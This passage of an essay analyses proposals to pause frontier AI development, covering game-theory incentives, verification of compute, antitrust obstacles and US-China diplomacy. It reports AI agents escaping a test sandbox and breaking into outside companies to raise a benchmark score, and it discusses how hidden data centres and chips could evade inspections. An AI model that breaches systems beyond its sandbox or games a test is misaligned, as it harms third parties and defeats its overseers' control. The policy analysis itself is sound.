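The Future of Life Institute's FAQ also answered the suspicion that scientists never stop voluntarily. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what the new combinations might do. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Scientists held back until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they agreed to prohibit some experiments and carry out others under containment rules. The institute credited the halt with building trust and with the "huge progress in biotechnology" that followed. The letter had listed other cases of restraint, including human cloning and changes to the human germline, the DNA that parents pass on to children.

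Ng thought Asilomar had been a good idea but was a poor analogy for AI. The biologists were working with monkey viruses, for example, and might have created a disease that escaped from the laboratory. He said that no government can switch off an escaped pathogen the way it can switch off a company's servers, and that an AI system could escape only by outwitting billions of people who did not want it to.

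Ng's reasons concern how dangerous AI is and do not weaken the evidence that a voluntary halt can work. Someone who believes an AI system could copy itself beyond its makers' reach can accept everything Ng said about pathogens and apply it to AI.

A better reason to doubt the Asilomar analogy is that the biologists had less to lose by waiting. Most were academics who relied on public grants, so their funders could hold them to the rules afterwards. OpenAI and Google were competing for customers, and no funding agency could restrain them. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause their work when they share a concern and no competitor is about to take their market.

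### The organisers' verdict six months later

In September 2023, as the six months ran out, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he was "overwhelmed" by how well that had worked. The MIT students who contacted signatories that spring had heard much the same, which makes it less likely that Tegmark was redefining success after the event.

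The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists developments since March: a stronger draft of the European AI law, congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and polls showing public concern. The institute could not show how much of this was due to the letter. The European law was in draft before the letter came out, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed politicians anyway. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the signatories had implied that only they cared about humanity, and that this had damaged their standing with the people who build AI.

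The institute now asked governments to register large accumulations of computing power and to license the deployment of powerful systems. Aguirre acknowledged that governments still needed the technical and legal means to steer or halt development, saying that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". In the same statement, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said that "no new laws have passed".

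By then Tegmark accepted half of Ng's argument, and perhaps always had. In AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he said that the heads of the leading labs were worried too but knew they could not pause alone, because a company that fell behind would replace its chief executive with someone willing to continue. Musk had signed the letter and then founded his own AI company. Tegmark said a pause would happen only if governments imposed safety standards "that force everyone to pause".

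## What enforcement would take and who would comply

Tegmark and Ng both thought that competition would keep the labs from pausing on their own. If they were right, a pause would require someone to change what a developer gains by continuing. The size of the change needed depends on why the labs kept going in 2023, which is less clear from the record than it first appears.

### What the labs did in 2023

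No coordinated pause took place. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter "changed nothing". He thinks the labs carried on because none could be confident that the others would stop.

OpenAI came closest to complying, though for its own reasons. In April 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at MIT that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). If he was right, the leading developer was already doing much of what the letter asked. But he did not announce a pause, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where one was needed.

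Developers ordinarily have gaps between their largest training runs, while they test the last model and prepare the next. OpenAI waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. A company in such a gap could keep a promise to pause for six months and lose almost nothing, while a rival halfway through a run would be delayed by the full six months. Inspectors who found no large run under way could confirm that the company was complying, but not whether the pause had slowed it down, because that depends on what it would otherwise have done. In 2023 there were no inspectors, so outsiders could not even check Altman's statement.

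### Why a developer would stop

A simple model with two developers shows the conditions under which a pause would hold. The payoffs in this table are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that developer.

| Outcome for one developer | If racing alone pays best | If a joint pause pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It races while its rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
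| It pauses while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

Suppose racing alone pays best. If the rival pauses, the developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is worth 1 more either way, although both developers would prefer a joint pause to a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone don't solve it, since a developer that is certain its rival has stopped still does better by racing. It will comply only if

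probability of detection × penalty > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than twice the gain from cheating to deter it, and if they catch a tenth, more than ten times the gain. A developer that stood to gain $5 billion by cheating, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught, would have to face a fine of more than $20 billion.

Both developers might prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, perhaps because they fear what they are building, but neither would want to pause alone. In that case, if q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Pausing is better when 1 + 3q is greater than 2 + q, which means q is more than one half. Each developer will therefore pause once it thinks the other is more likely than not to pause. Good inspections might be enough, because they let each developer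 see that the other has stopped.

A pause is harder to sustain when there are more rivals. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each pauses independently with probability q, and the pause fails if any one of them keeps going. The probability that all five pause is then q⁵, which is above one half only if q is above 87%.

Ng's argument assumes that a lab gains most by racing while the others pause, so only government penalties can keep labs to a pause. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ, which offered the Asilomar biologists as a precedent, makes more sense if a lab gains most when all of them pause. The outcome in 2023 doesn't settle which assumption is right, because labs that cannot check on one another may race in either case. Felstead's explanation, that no lab trusted the others to follow, fits the institute's assumption at least as well as Ng's.

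### Anthropic's conditional offer

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company expected it would slow down or temporarily pause if systems existed to check that other developers at or near the frontier had also stopped. They reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, and warned that AI might become able to design its own successors.

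A developer would behave this way if a joint pause were its best outcome. But Favaro and Clark also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead. A developer with that incentive would do best by racing alone. Anthropic may want a joint pause and suspect that some of its rivals don't. If so, getting those rivals to comply would take penalties as well as inspections, and Favaro and Clark discuss only inspections.

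They also argued that checking compliance would be harder than in arms control, because training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and the chips, electricity and data that go into them have many other uses. Countries have built inspection systems for other complex technologies, as in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the equipment and the trust took decades to develop. A pause would also need agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, none of which the 2023 letter included.

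A company gives up little by promising to pause under conditions that nobody can currently meet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that Anthropic appealed for a slowdown while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a test that needs no treaty, in which the lab with the best model would give everyone else access to it but stop using it for its own frontier research. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he argued that a company asking for one should begin with its own staff.

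Anthropic says a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly just give someone else the lead. It had once committed to pausing under certain conditions. It dropped that commitment in the third version of its safety policy, arguing that some promises only make sense if other companies match them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The argument is reasonable, but any company could use it to avoid ever going first.

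### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July by employees of several frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2023 signatories wanted a halt to begin while the means of enforcing it were still being developed, whereas these employees wanted the means in place first, so that a slowdown would be possible if the world needed one.

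The signatories were also much closer to the work of building AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. By one count on the first evening, 546 signatories came from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Few if any came from Musk's AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

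The endorsements are evidence that these two companies would rather slow down together than race, at least in some circumstances. They are weaker evidence that either would keep to an agreement if cheating were easy. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the statement from the other side, saying it was "softpedaling" a danger that many experts consider existential. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving AI. The statement's vagueness probably helped it collect signatures, since people who disagreed about whether or when to slow down could still agree to prepare.

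Other critics thought the companies' conduct didn't match their words. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Bores's criticism is more damaging, because it is hard for a company to justify resisting audits while calling for inspections of its rivals' data centres.

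### OpenAI stops, partly and alone

A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a locked test environment. The agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many projects involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting for more secure computers. Anthropic, which found that its models had also breached real systems during testing, paused some training too. Both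 companies had largely restarted by September, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early that month.

So a frontier developer can stop part of its work without waiting for its rivals, which one would not expect from a strict reading of Ng's argument. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents attack other firms during training may face lawsuits and lose customers, and it needs to repair its systems whatever its rivals do. OpenAI also chose what to halt and when to resume, and continued smaller-scale training while its largest planned run was on hold. This is good evidence that labs will stop to fix an urgent problem of their own, but little evidence of whether they would stop for six months to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

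### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to find the chips, keep track of new ones and make sure none were secretly training a forbidden model. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and some need little new technology.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Ordinary equipment that inspectors could use now | Permission to enter |
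| Protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff | Precedents from other fields | Evidence that it works when a government controls the staff |
| Tracking AI chips from the factory | A supply chain with very few firms | An agreed register, and a way to find chips already sold |
| Measuring a data centre's power use or the traffic between its chips | Designs and simulations | Tested devices that the operator cannot tamper with |
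| Building checks into the chips | Basic security features in some chips | Versions that could withstand a hostile government |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend combining several such methods so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. They expect the methods based on people to be ready first, and think that governments could get round the technical ones until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly finds that the vast majority of the approaches it covers need years of work, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a country that lets inspectors walk through its data centres doesn't need chips that report their own location.

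Inspectors would also need to know what the chips in a known data centre were doing, since an operator could claim to be answering users' questions while training a new model. They could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but only on computers that both countries trusted. Power use might also reveal training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a simple meter detected nearly all training when the operator did not try to hide it, and most of it within a day when the operator tried to. If real meters worked as well, cheating at a declared site would not be worth the risk. With an 80% chance of detection, the penalty in the first model would only have to exceed 1.25.

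Undeclared sites are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they paid the least attention to how chips could be acquired and hidden. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential manufacturing machines. Chips already in use are much harder to track. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave something like a million unaccounted for.

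Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because of its cooling equipment. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container and looks like nothing in particular. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it allows a rough calculation of what a cheat could achieve. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 of them running for six months (1.6 × 10^7 seconds) would complete

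10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10^7 ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

That is about three times the estimate for GPT-4, and according to Kaplan's disclosure, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26. Favaro and Clark were therefore right to worry about concealment, though there is more reason to worry in 2026 than there was in 2023, when fewer chips were in circulation. As algorithms improve, anyone secretly violating a pause will need smaller and smaller sites.

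All of this concerns detection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors catch a violator, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also sets enforcement aside. That gap might not matter much if each side gains most from a joint pause, but if a side would gain more by racing alone, enforcement matters as much as detection.

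### Who could impose a penalty

The labs might write penalties into a contract among themselves, but American competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering its purpose. Felstead thinks a formal pause could fall under that rule. A company that stops alone is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a joint pause more effective also increase the legal risk, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement existed.

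The labs could each sign a separate contract with an auditor who tested their models and ordered pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend under antitrust law, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A safety defence might also fail, since the Supreme Court rejected one when engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public. A court might be more receptive if the risks from AI were catastrophic, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

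Congress could remove the legal problem by ordering developers to stop when their models crossed a specified threshold, because developers who obeyed a law would not be conspiring. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to do this. The legal problem supports the practical half of Ng's case more strongly than anything Ng said, because the labs need governments to make a pact binding and may also need them to make it legal.

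Some American politicians have since moved in that direction. In August Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' statement and called for "clear, mandatory rules" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged all frontier labs to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This requirement could help with inspections later, but it doesn't limit training.

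The federal government has already shown that it can quickly restrict a model's release. In 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a restricted release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a de facto secret licensing system. Because the arrangement exempts Chinese models that anyone can download, it restrains American developers but not some of their foreign rivals, which is close to what Gates warned against in 2023.

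### Washington and Beijing

On 8 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

The second half of his remark implies that pausing alone would be a disaster, far worse than the 1 in the table. If a joint pause is still the best outcome but the lone pauser gets −10, the expected value of pausing is 14q − 10, and that of racing is still 2 + q. A government would then have to be more than 92% sure that the other had stopped for pausing to be the better choice, so a treaty that would reassure two companies might not reassure Bessent.

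His prediction about China is harder to assess. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to cooperate, since an AI that escaped control and caused chaos would threaten its rule, and the Party probably fears an American lab more than its own. Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control. But in a post, China's state broadcaster called on the United States to investigate its own companies and have outsiders audit them before asking China to restrict any models. Neither government has offered to go first, and a government may want to control AI without being willing to stop developing it.

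The US and China have at least begun to talk about AI. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. At that meeting, the presidents agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government explained how this would work.

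None of these agreements limits training or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel could still be useful if it gives officials practice in sharing bad news. On 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) set out methods, some far from ready, that the two countries could use to check each other's commitments. It also called for research that both countries could trust.

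Amodei sets much the same condition as Bessent but draws a different conclusion. In December he said that the United States should pause only if China did too. He put the chances at "very low" and added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).
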